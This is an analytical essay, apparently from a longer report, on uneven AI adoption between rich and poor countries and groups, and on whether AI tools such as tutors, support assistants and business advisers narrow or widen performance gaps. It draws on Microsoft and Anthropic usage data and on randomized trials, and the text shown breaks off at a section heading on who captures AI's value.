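Microsoft groups countries into a Global North of wealthy industrial economies, including Japan and South Korea, and a Global South of mostly poorer ones. The first three rows of the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from Microsoft's September report, as described by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

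| Period | North | South | Percentage-point gap | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 2.09 |

The percentage-point gap is one rate minus the other, and the ratio is one rate divided by the other. From the second half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the gap grew by almost a fifth, while the ratio rose only from 1.75 to 1.78. As with Krueger's figures on computers at work, how fast the divide seems to be growing depends on the measure.

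The same choice affects descriptions of growth. Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North was "growing more than twice as fast" as in the South in early 2026. That is true in percentage points, since the North gained 2.8 and the South 1.3. But relative to their previous levels, the North's rate grew by 11 percent and the South's by 9 percent, a much smaller difference. In the next quarter, the South's rate grew slightly faster in relative terms, by about 5.2 percent compared with 4.7 percent.

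Individual countries can differ even more. The share of people using AI in the United Arab Emirates rose 10.7 points between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from 59.4 to 70.1 percent. In Laos it rose from about 6 percent to about 8. Yet Laos is on Microsoft's list of the economies where AI use is growing fastest, because its share grew by 31 percent relative to where it started, while the Emirates, at 18 percent, is not.

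A company that wanted to sound optimistic could also cite the number of users. The world average of 18.8 percent implies that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the Global South. Roughly two-thirds of AI users therefore live there, as do about two-thirds of those who started using AI after the second half of 2025. These figures support a claim that AI is reaching many people in poorer countries, but they mostly reflect those countries' large populations.

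### Why a gap can widen before it closes

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up as more people hear about the technology, and slows again when few people are left to adopt it. If poorer countries follow the same curve a few years later, the percentage-point gap will grow for a while even though they are on course to catch up.

The odds of use are the number of users divided by the number of non-users, so a usage rate of 20 percent means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. On a logistic curve, the simplest S-shaped curve, the odds grow by the same percentage every year. Suppose they double every two years in both regions, and the South is two years behind.

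| Year | North | South | Percentage-point gap | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 8.9 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 20.0% | 13.3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 6 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 16.7 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 8 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 1.20 | 2 |
| 10 | 88.9% | 80.0% | 8.9 | 1.11 | 2 |

The South's rate in each row is the North's rate from two years earlier. This delay stays the same over the ten years, but the gap almost doubles and then shrinks, while the ratio falls steadily. Of these measures, only the odds ratio, the North's odds divided by the South's, stays the same. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because it rises in a straight line on a logistic curve. With a fixed delay, the difference between the two regions' log-odds is therefore constant.

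A widening gap is therefore weak evidence that poorer countries are being left behind permanently, at least while most people in every country don't yet use AI. A falling ratio is equally weak evidence that they are catching up, because in this example the ratio falls even though the delay does not shrink.

In Microsoft's data, the odds ratio rose from 2.00 to 2.09. If it had stayed at 2.00 while the South reached 16.2 percent, the North would have been at 27.9 percent instead of 28.8, and the gap would have grown by about 1.1 points instead of 2.0. A constant delay would therefore produce slightly more than half of the increase, and the rest suggests that the South fell a little further behind.

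That conclusion is tentative. An extra 0.9 points is small compared with the uncertainty about phones, and it could disappear if people in the South were moving to AI apps that Microsoft can't see. The odds ratio comparison also depends on both regions eventually reaching the same level. If a third of people in the South never get online, adoption there will level off early and the gap will not close, whatever the odds ratio was at the start.

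Giving the delay in years is probably the easiest way to explain it to readers unfamiliar with log-odds. The South's rate rose by 3.1 points in about a year. At that pace, it would need roughly two more years to reach 22.9 percent, the North's rate in the first half of 2025, so the South is about three years behind.

### Internet access, language and price

Some of the gap comes from unequal internet access, which AI companies did not create. Microsoft reports that about 90 percent of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66 percent in the South. By a rough calculation, 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South used AI in the first quarter of 2026, a gap of about 7 points instead of the 12 across the whole population.

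Misra and colleagues made a similar comparison for the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates. Only 9 percent of working-age people there used AI, compared with 17 percent in the full set of 111 countries. Among people who were online, 23 percent used AI, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. They concluded that the main barrier was access, not a lack of demand.

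Projections of what would happen if everyone got online may be too optimistic. The first people to get internet access in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than those still waiting for it, so the next group may have less use for a chatbot or less skill with one. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that newly connected people could differ in this way. Other obstacles may also remain after people get access, as with the One Laptop per Child program.

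AI companies have more control over language and price. In South Korea, AI use rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the earlier part of this rise to government policy, a fashion for AI images in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, and large improvements in models' Korean. On a Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. These changes happened at around the same time, so the national figures can't show how much each contributed.

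The spread of DeepSeek is better evidence that price and availability matter. The Chinese company offered a free chatbot and published its model's weights in January 2025. According to Misra and colleagues, the share of people using AI in China then rose from 8 to 20 percent. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions, helped by partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Some of its African users might otherwise have used a free American chatbot, so DeepSeek's popularity doesn't show how many people it brought to AI for the first time.

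### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic measures differences between countries with a representation ratio. In general, this is a group's share of users divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means a group is represented in proportion to its size. A group with 10 percent of the people and 20 percent of the users has a ratio of 2.

The Anthropic AI Usage Index divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In September 2025, Anthropic reported values of 4.57 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.20 for Nigeria. India's use was thus about a quarter of what it would have been if use were proportional to working-age population. India still ranked second among countries in total Claude use because so many people live there.

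Dividing Misra and colleagues' estimate for each country by the world average gives a similar ratio for users of all AI services.

| Country | Anthropic's index, Claude only | Ratio from Microsoft's estimates, all services |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.57 | 3.9 |
| India | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 | 0.58 |

India is heavily underrepresented in the first column and almost proportionally represented in the second. One reason is that Claude is especially popular with programmers, while many other people use ChatGPT. Another is that Anthropic counts conversations and Microsoft counts people, so someone who uses Claude all day affects Anthropic's index much more than someone who tries it once. Anthropic also leaves out countries where it does not offer Claude, including China. A reader who saw only Anthropic's index would greatly underestimate how many Indians use AI.

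Anthropic (2026) updated its figures in March with conversations from one week in February. The top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, had risen from 45 to 48 percent, so the countries with the heaviest use per person had moved slightly further ahead of the others. The adjustment gives each country's rate of use per person equal weight, so Singapore counts as much as India and the 48 percent is not a share of all conversations.

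Within the United States, use became more even across states. The ten states with the most use per person accounted for 38 percent of the adjusted total, down from 40 percent in the previous report. If people in every state used Claude equally, any ten states would account for about 20 percent. The top five states' share had fallen faster, from 30 percent in August 2025 to 24 percent in February 2026.

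But the states were converging more slowly than before. Anthropic had estimated that they would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, and it now estimated five to nine. Both forecasts depend on a trend measured over a few months continuing for years. One more round of data roughly doubled the estimate, so a company should not use it to promise equal use by a particular date.

Claude also seems to be spreading beyond its earliest users. Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent of the total between November 2025 and February 2026, and the share of coursework and programming fell. Anthropic notes that early adopters with technical and high-value uses still make up most users in poorer countries. It also finds that people who have used Claude for longer tend to get better results, so those who start late could still be at a disadvantage after use evens out.

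### Does national income explain the gap?

In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that GDP per capita, a country's economic output per person, explained differences in adoption well. A country with 1 percent higher GDP per capita than another tended to use Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. The *Financial Times* wrote in a headline that rich countries' greater use of AI "risks deepening inequality".

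*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), a critique published that month, disputes both the analysis and the headline. Its author split the countries into three income groups and found that the relationship between income and use was weaker within each. Among middle-income countries, GDP per capita explained only about 17 percent of the variation in use, and 1 percent more income went with about 0.44 percent more use. These results exclude the Seychelles, where use appeared to be many times higher than in similar countries, probably because people elsewhere were routing their internet traffic through it.

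The 17 percent figure is less damaging to Anthropic than it sounds. Age explains most of the difference in height among children from 2 to 18, but very little among children from 9 to 11, because their ages barely differ. Income will likewise explain less among countries with similar incomes, even if it matters just as much. The lower slope of 0.44 is better evidence against a single worldwide rule, since narrowing the range of incomes should not in itself make the slope smaller, though it is based on only 37 countries.

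Misra and colleagues also found a strong correlation in Microsoft's data between countries' rankings by GDP per capita and by AI use. It was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this correlation comes from their method, which multiplies by the number of devices, and richer countries have more devices. Countries with similar incomes can still differ widely in AI use. Jordan and Indonesia both had a GDP per capita between $4,400 and $4,900, but 25 percent of working-age people used AI in Jordan and 12 percent in Indonesia.

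The critique is more convincing about how much anyone can infer from Claude usage. Claude is one company's product, and the figures for each country come mainly from its consumer version, where 46 percent of use was for work, compared with 74 percent among customers who connect to the model through an API. A country's low figure may mean that people there prefer ChatGPT or that companies use AI in ways the consumer data don't include. Anthropic also didn't estimate the effects of AI on wages or economic growth, so its report could not support a headline about future inequality.

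The author's own calculations do not suggest that poorer countries are catching up, though. Between August and November 2025, Claude use grew by 26 percent in the typical high-income country, 14 percent in the typical middle-income country and 22 percent in the typical low-income country.

### Checking the estimates against surveys

Surveys, which don't depend on one company's customers, suggest that Microsoft's estimates are much too low for some countries. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of that year was 28.3 percent.

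Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used generative AI in the previous three months. In 2025, 48 percent of Danes and 20 percent of Italians said yes. Microsoft's figures for the second half of that year were almost equal, at 28.7 percent for Denmark and 27.8 percent for Italy. If many people in both countries opted out of telemetry, mixing national figures with the global average could produce this pattern by pulling a high figure down and a low one up.

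Surveys have errors too. Bick, Blandin and Deming recruited people online, who may be keener on technology than average, and some respondents may exaggerate or forget their AI use. But a general tendency to exaggerate wouldn't explain why Microsoft and Eurostat disagree about whether Danes are much more likely than Italians to use AI.

Misra and colleagues describe the United States and Denmark as using less AI than their wealth would predict, but the method may explain both shortfalls. If Microsoft underestimates use in the United States, which has a large share of the North's population, the true gap between North and South could be considerably wider than 12.6 points. It could also be narrower if Microsoft misses even more phone users in the South. Comparable surveys in large, poorer countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria would do more to establish the size of the gap than another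 quarter of telemetry.

### Age, education, income and gender

National averages hide large differences between people in the same country. The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, found in early 2025 that 52 percent of US adults with a postgraduate degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of those whose education ended with high school.

Age made an even bigger difference. Between early 2024 and early 2025, the share of people who had used ChatGPT rose from 43 to 58 percent among adults under 30, and from 6 to 10 percent among those 65 and over. The gap widened from 37 to 48 points, but the ratio fell from about 7 to about 6. The odds ratio was around 12 both times, which is roughly what we would expect if older people were following younger people's adoption curve with a constant delay. It would therefore be misleading to say either that older Americans were falling further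 behind or that they were catching up.

Some of the best evidence on income and gender comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a large survey of workers in 11 occupations to government records. Workers who used ChatGPT were already earning slightly more than non-users before it existed, so using it can't explain the whole pay gap between the two groups. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work.

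The gender gap may have narrowed since Humlum and Vestergaard did their survey in late 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI reported that by mid-2025, slightly more than half of ChatGPT users whose first names are typically male or female had female names. But that figure covers every kind of use, so women could still be using AI less at work.

### Any use and regular use

Most of these figures count a person who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day. Microsoft wrote in its first-quarter report that the "intensity of use" had increased in leading economies, but its evidence was that 26 economies now had more than 30 percent of people using AI. That doesn't show how much each person used it.

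Regular use is much less common. In late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 23 percent of American workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and 9 percent used it every workday. Both figures have probably risen a good deal in the two years since, but the difference between them shows how much the measured rate of use depends on the survey question.

Two groups can be equally likely to use AI but differ greatly in how much they use it. Suppose a rich town and a poor town have the same population, and half the people in each use a chatbot. Users in the rich town have one conversation a day, while those in the poor town have one a month. A survey that asked about any use would find no gap, but a company that counted conversations would find that about 97 percent came from the rich town.

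Two groups can have equal shares of AI users and still differ in access. People in a poor town, for example, may use a chatbot less than people in a richer one because their free plan runs out or because the chatbot handles their language badly. A researcher should therefore record the share of each group who use AI at all, the share who use it at least weekly, and how much the typical user in each group does with it. More use is not always better, because a tenant who needs one good letter a year gains nothing from writing more.

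## Does using AI narrow differences in what people can do?

To find out whether AI helps weaker performers catch up, researchers have to answer three separate questions. Does AI raise average performance? Does it help weaker performers more than stronger ones? Do people keep the ability when they no longer have the tool?

Using AI can raise average performance and narrow the gap between people without improving their own skills. Suppose a novice's letters to landlords score 40 out of 100 and a paralegal's score 80. With a chatbot, the novice scores 70 and the paralegal 90. The average rises from 60 to 80, and the gap halves from 40 points to 20. But a novice who scores 40 again when the chatbot is down has not learned to write better letters.

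Relying on a tool isn't a failure in itself, but it becomes a problem when people can lose access to the tool, as users of Anthropic's best models did for 19 days in June 2026, or when they need the unaided skill to notice its mistakes.

### Writing and customer service

Early evidence suggested that AI narrows gaps in performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those who had it took 40 percent less time on average, graders rated their work 18 percent higher, and weaker writers gained most. Because the tasks were short and self-contained, the experiment is weak evidence about work that depends on knowing a client or an organization well.

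Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In a 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a gain of 34 percent for novices and low-skilled agents. They suggested that the assistant had spread the best agents' practices to the rest.

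The employer did not choose at random who got the assistant first, so a randomized trial is a useful check. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one run with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where two of the researchers work. Agents with the AI assistant handled chats faster, and customers gave them higher ratings. But customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem.

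Agents with low ratings before the trial improved most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. The best agents spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly when they used the assistant, perhaps because it disrupted a routine that already worked.

The gap in ratings at Alibaba therefore narrowed because weaker agents' ratings rose and stronger agents' ratings fell. People who hear that a tool "narrows the gap" will probably assume that weak performers rose to the level of strong ones, so a company should report the change for each group as well as the gap, and use more than one measure. From ratings alone, Alibaba would have concluded that its weaker agents were solving more problems, when they may mainly have become quicker and more pleasant to deal with.

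### Business advice in Kenya

Running a business involves more open-ended decisions than customer support does. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether an AI adviser built on GPT-4 could help with such decisions. The sample was 640 Kenyan owners of farms, restaurants, clothing shops and other small businesses, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches. Half, chosen at random, could consult the adviser on WhatsApp, and the rest received standard training guides from the International Labour Organization.

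Over about two and a half months, the researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, and those with strong businesses may have done more than 15 percent better. If a weak business had made $100 a month and a strong one $200, such changes would leave them with $90 and $230, so the strong business would make about two and a half times as much as the weak one instead of twice as much. The estimate for strong businesses is less certain, and both estimates depend on owners' reports of their own finances.

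Weak and strong owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could cost them money without solving the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to choose suggestions that suited their circumstances.

The speed of feedback may explain why the result differs from those in customer support. An agent who sends a bad reply usually hears about it from the customer within minutes. A shopkeeper who cuts prices may not know for months whether it was a mistake, and by then many other things will have changed. When feedback is slow, benefiting from advice takes judgment, which people who are struggling may have less of.

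Poor judgment in using AI can also harm people who did not choose to use it. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomized trial of an AI assistant for teachers. Students whose teachers had the assistant felt less motivated to learn. The drop was largest among students of teachers who had been weaker before the trial, and those students also scored lower on their final exams.

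*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of the evidence, reports that equalizing effects have been more common in research so far. But that pattern depends on which jobs researchers happened to study. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant should not use results from call centers to support a claim about every kind of work.

### When the tool is gone

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when students lose access to AI, in an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practice mathematics with GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17 percent worse on an exam that everyone took unaided. Students with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better in practice and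 about as well as those without AI on the exam.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) regard this result as consistent with the case for AI tutors that coach students without giving them the answers. But the hints only prevented harm. Students who received them did more than twice as well in practice as those who practiced without AI, yet learned about the same amount.

Other experiments have found that unrestricted AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on later tests without it, and they kept the advantage a week later. Contractor and Reyes reported in their March 2026 draft that middle-performing students, rather than the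 weakest, gained most.

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students, who prepared for an exam and were rewarded for good results. An AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first.

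These results may differ from Bastani's because the students had different goals. Students with a page of exercises can finish it by copying answers, while students who have to understand a new topic before a test have a reason to ask for explanations. The students also differed in age, so the experiments don't show which difference mattered.

There is some evidence that workers also learn from using AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that support agents who had used an AI assistant were more productive during outages, when they got no suggestions, than they had been before it was introduced. This is consistent with agents remembering good replies the assistant had shown them. But a study of outages, or a test a week later, can't show whether someone who drafts every letter with AI for five years will still be able to write a good one alone.

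### Three trials of AI tutors

A personal tutor is one of the most common examples of what AI might give everyone. Human tutoring is among the most effective ways to help struggling students, but intensive programs often cost several thousand dollars per student a year. Three randomized trials reported in 2026 tested whether AI could provide similar help, and their results differ widely.

In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested a feature of Google's chatbot that guides students through a problem. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the free learning website Khan Academy. At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, tested an assistant that drew on each course's materials.

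| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in grades 7 and 8 | Middle-school students behind in mathematics, in 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| How students met the tutor | Teachers planned lessons around it, and pairs of students shared a device | It was one click away during daily remedial sessions | It was available on the course website |
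| How much they used it | 69 percent had at least 12 hours | The typical student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15 percent ever used it |
| Effect on scores or grades, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |
| Who gained or lost most | Stronger students gained more | No clear difference | Students whose parents had not been to college lost more |

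The most obvious difference is how much teachers organized students' use of the tool. In Sierra Leone, a teacher introduced the lesson, had pairs work through it with Gemini, and then led a discussion. In Tennessee, students could ignore the tutor while they did their exercises, and most did. They messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5 percent of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

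The Sierra Leone result is encouraging but imprecise, since the true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google makes the product, but the researchers published their plan in advance, and an outside organization wrote and scored the tests. Only 1,423 of the 1,763 students had complete results, according to the AEA RCT Registry. The other classes had ordinary lessons without the app, so some of the gain might have come from the devices or from how teachers structured the lessons. The devices alone are an unlikely explanation, given what happened with laptops in Peru.

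In Sierra Leone, the tutor widened the gap between students. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for every standard deviation by which a student was ahead at the start. A student who started one standard deviation above average would therefore have gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below average about 0.06. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this and suspect that weaker students benefited less because they were less motivated, weaker at reading and less familiar with computers.

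In Tennessee, the gains were about what earlier research would predict for practice on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the founder's response to the trial, emphasizes a larger figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The smaller figures of 0.06 to 0.08 also cover students who left the remedial program as they improved, so they are the right ones for judging what a school district gets by offering it. The 0.14 figure is appropriate for claims about how much the program helps students who stay in it.

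The program cost only about $15 per student a year, so even a small gain may be worth paying for. It also went only to students who were behind. A tool that helps everyone equally can still narrow a gap if the people who are behind get it first. That depends less on the tool than on how schools and governments choose to distribute it.

The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only 15 percent of students used the assistant. If it affected only those students, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent, which is not believable.

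Something else therefore probably explains much of the difference. Instructors who had the assistant may have taught differently, or students may have used their course websites less because they expected help from AI. The result could also be due to chance, since each group had only 15 instructors and a few strict graders could have affected it. Across all courses, the estimated fall was 0.29, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Only two instructors ended the semester with the assistant set to guide students toward answers, so it wasn't really acting as a tutor.

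*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a benefit in a larger trial, which covered 7,200 university students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. As in Sierra Leone, teachers decided how AI fitted into the course.

The AI's ability to teach may no longer be the main obstacle. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students learned equally well from the AI and the humans. But the experiment began with students already in a tutoring session, a step most students in Tennessee skipped. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for "a keen, engaged student" but that most students don't use it that way.

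Getting students to spend more time with an AI tutor may not be enough either. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found that human tutors could increase young children's use of an AI reading program, but according to Oreopoulos and Low, the children's reading scores did not improve. A more promising approach is to offer AI help when a student makes a mistake. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found signs of lasting gains from building AI help into exercises that students had to master before moving on, although the statistical evidence was weak.

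### Do people get better with experience?

In March 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for country, choice of model and type of use.

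Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The figures therefore don't show whether a program ran correctly or a landlord fixed the heating.

Anthropic offers learning as one explanation for experienced users' higher success rate, but it acknowledges two others. Early users may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Departures alone could produce a gap. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of them succeed in 60 percent of their conversations and half in 70 percent, and nobody improves. If 40 people from the less successful half leave, the success rate among those who remain is about 68 percent, compared with 65 percent for a new group with the original mix. Experienced users would seem about 3 points better without having learned anything.

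The reason experienced users do better matters for people who start late. If experience makes people better, newcomers can improve with practice or training, though they may stay behind those who keep learning. If the difference comes from who signs up and who stays, more time with Claude won't help newcomers much. Anthropic could investigate this by following everyone who joined in a given month, including those who later left, and checking whether the same people improved on similar tasks. An experiment that trained a random group of new users would be better still.

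Studies of educational software have the same problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a math program called Goblins that was available to about 6,000 students in Arizona. Regular users scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. But motivated students probably practice more and do better on tests anyway, so the comparison can't show how much Goblins helped.

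### Delegating a whole task

The assistants in the workplace trials above suggested text or gave advice, and a person decided what to do with it. An AI agent can instead carry out a whole task. This could change who benefits, because the user no longer needs to be good at each step but must describe the goal clearly and catch mistakes.

Suppose an expert working alone gets 95 percent of tasks right and a novice gets 50 percent. Both start delegating to an agent that gets 80 percent right. The expert finds and corrects 90 percent of the agent's mistakes, and the novice corrects 20 percent. The expert now gets 98 percent right and the novice 84 percent, so the gap has fallen from 45 points to 14. The remaining gap comes entirely from the expert being better at finding and correcting the agent's mistakes.

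The novice gains much less from a less reliable agent. If the agent got only 40 percent of tasks right, the expert would get 94 percent right with its help, slightly worse than working alone, and the novice 52 percent. More reliable agents should therefore narrow gaps on tasks with a clear right answer. They may not narrow them on tasks like running a shop in Kenya, where it is hard to tell which decisions were correct.

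Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to refine their work over several exchanges and less likely to hand over a task completely. They may have learned that checking improves the results, but they also brought Claude more demanding work, which needs more discussion. A trial of agents should give novices and experts the same tasks and record which mistakes each person fails to catch. It should also test the novices alone afterward, since someone who delegates every task may get little practice at doing or judging the work.

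### Narrower among users, wider across the population

A tool can narrow differences among its users but widen them across the whole population when better-off people are much more likely to use it. The table shows scores out of 100 for the work of two equally large groups of workers.

| | Lower-paid group | Better-paid group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the tool | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Score with the tool | 65 | 80 | 15 |
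| Share who use it | 20% | 60% | 40 percentage points |
| Average for the whole group | 53 | 76 | 23 |

A lower-paid worker who uses the tool gains 15 points and a better-paid one gains 10, so the gap among users shrinks from 20 points to 15. But only 20 percent of the lower-paid group use the tool, compared with 60 percent of the better-paid group. The lower-paid group's average therefore rises by 3 points and the better-paid group's by 6, which widens the gap between the two groups to 23 points. A company that tested only its users would report that AI narrowed the gap, even though a government survey of the whole workforce would show that the gap had widened.

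The gap across the population grows whenever the better-off group's lead in adoption is proportionally larger than the other group's lead in gains per user. In the example, better-paid workers are three times as likely to use the tool, but lower-paid users gain only one and a half times as much. If 40 percent of the lower-paid group used it, the gap would stay at 20, and with any higher share it would shrink.

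In early 2025, American adults with a postgraduate degree were 2.9 times as likely to have used ChatGPT as those with only a high school education. To narrow the gap between the groups, the less educated users would have had to gain, on average, more than 2.9 times as much from it as the more educated users. That is possible for some tasks. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 draft, novice customer support agents gained 34 percent and the most skilled agents almost nothing, and no difference in adoption could outweigh that. But their employer supplied the tool, which removed much of the difference in access that exists outside a single workplace.

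The example assumes that the people who use the tool are typical of their group. But the first lower-paid workers to try it may be the ones who would gain most, and the benefit could shrink as others join them. To estimate the effect on a population, researchers therefore need both a trial of what the tool does and a survey of who uses it.

### How the gains spread across occupations

Researchers find the same contrast when they compare occupations. An assistant may help the weakest agents in a call center most, while software developers, who earn far more than even the strong agents, get most of the time savings in the economy.

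In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimated how AI's gains are spread across occupations within countries. They used samples of about a million conversations with Claude, each matched to a task from a particular occupation. They ranked each country's occupations by pay and calculated a concentration index, which is 0 if the gains are spread evenly across the pay scale, positive if they go mainly to better-paid occupations, and negative if they go mainly to worse-paid ones.

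The standard version of such an index would be 0.95 if the best-paid 5 percent of workers shared all the gains equally, and 0.5 if the best-paid half did. Fan and Nguyen's figure was 0.49 for the United States and 0.98 for Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5 percent of workers. Almost none of the measured gains in Tanzania came from the farm work, manual labor and services that employ most people there.

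The index was positive in nearly every country, but it fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. A fall was more likely in countries where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen think this is because models have learned more about how institutions work in those countries.

These figures are a rough guide at best. Fan and Nguyen know what task a conversation resembles but not who was typing, so a student's homework can count as work in education. Claude is popular with programmers, so the index may have fallen partly because Claude gained a broader range of customers, rather than because whole countries changed how they use AI. The data also leave out the systems that businesses build on Claude. Many of these are for programming, so Fan and Nguyen expect that including them would make the gains look even more concentrated.

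The estimates of time saved also matter a great deal. A conversation about modifying software counts as saving about 3.2 hours, and one about answering a customer's question about 0.3. A model estimated these figures without anyone observing people at work, and saving an hour doesn't necessarily mean producing an hour's more output. The estimates also don't show who benefits from the time saved. A worker might go home early or earn more, or an employer might hire fewer people, and Fan and Nguyen leave open whether workers or firms will keep the gains.

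## Who receives the profits and who makes the decisions?

A company can spread the use of AI widely and still keep most of the money and all of the decisions. One test of who gets the money comes from Microsoft's Kevin Scott. Asked in 2021 what AI developers would be disappointed not to have achieved in ten years, he said AI would have failed if the bulk of its value went to a handful of West Coast companies (Scale Events transcript). He also wanted developers to measure "real human benefit", and he expected big problems if they didn't get these things right within two years.

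The standard is somewhat credible because Microsoft, headquartered near Seattle, would be one of the handful. It also fits Scott's statement to Fortune (2019) that a platform company creates opportunity without concentrating all the economic value in one firm. But he did not define value, and the result of his test depends on the definition.

### Four ways to count value

Suppose a tenant would pay up to $30 for a letter to her landlord, and a chatbot company charges her $2. The company spends $1.50 of that revenue on computing, and the remaining 50 cents is profit, which belongs to its shareholders. The tenant gains $28, the difference between what the letter was worth to her and what she paid, which economists call consumer surplus. A paralegal who used to write such letters may lose that work and the wages from it.

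The company keeps less than 2 percent of the value if value is defined as profit plus consumer surplus, but receives all of it if value is defined as the money that changes hands. Both descriptions are accurate, and a company and its critics will tend to choose different ones.

Evidence on wages and employment is still limited. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on Danish workers' earnings or hours up to 2024. A Stanford team reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed occupations. Neither study covers the much more capable models of 2026. The distribution of shareholder gains is clearer, since the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

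### The case that users get most of the value

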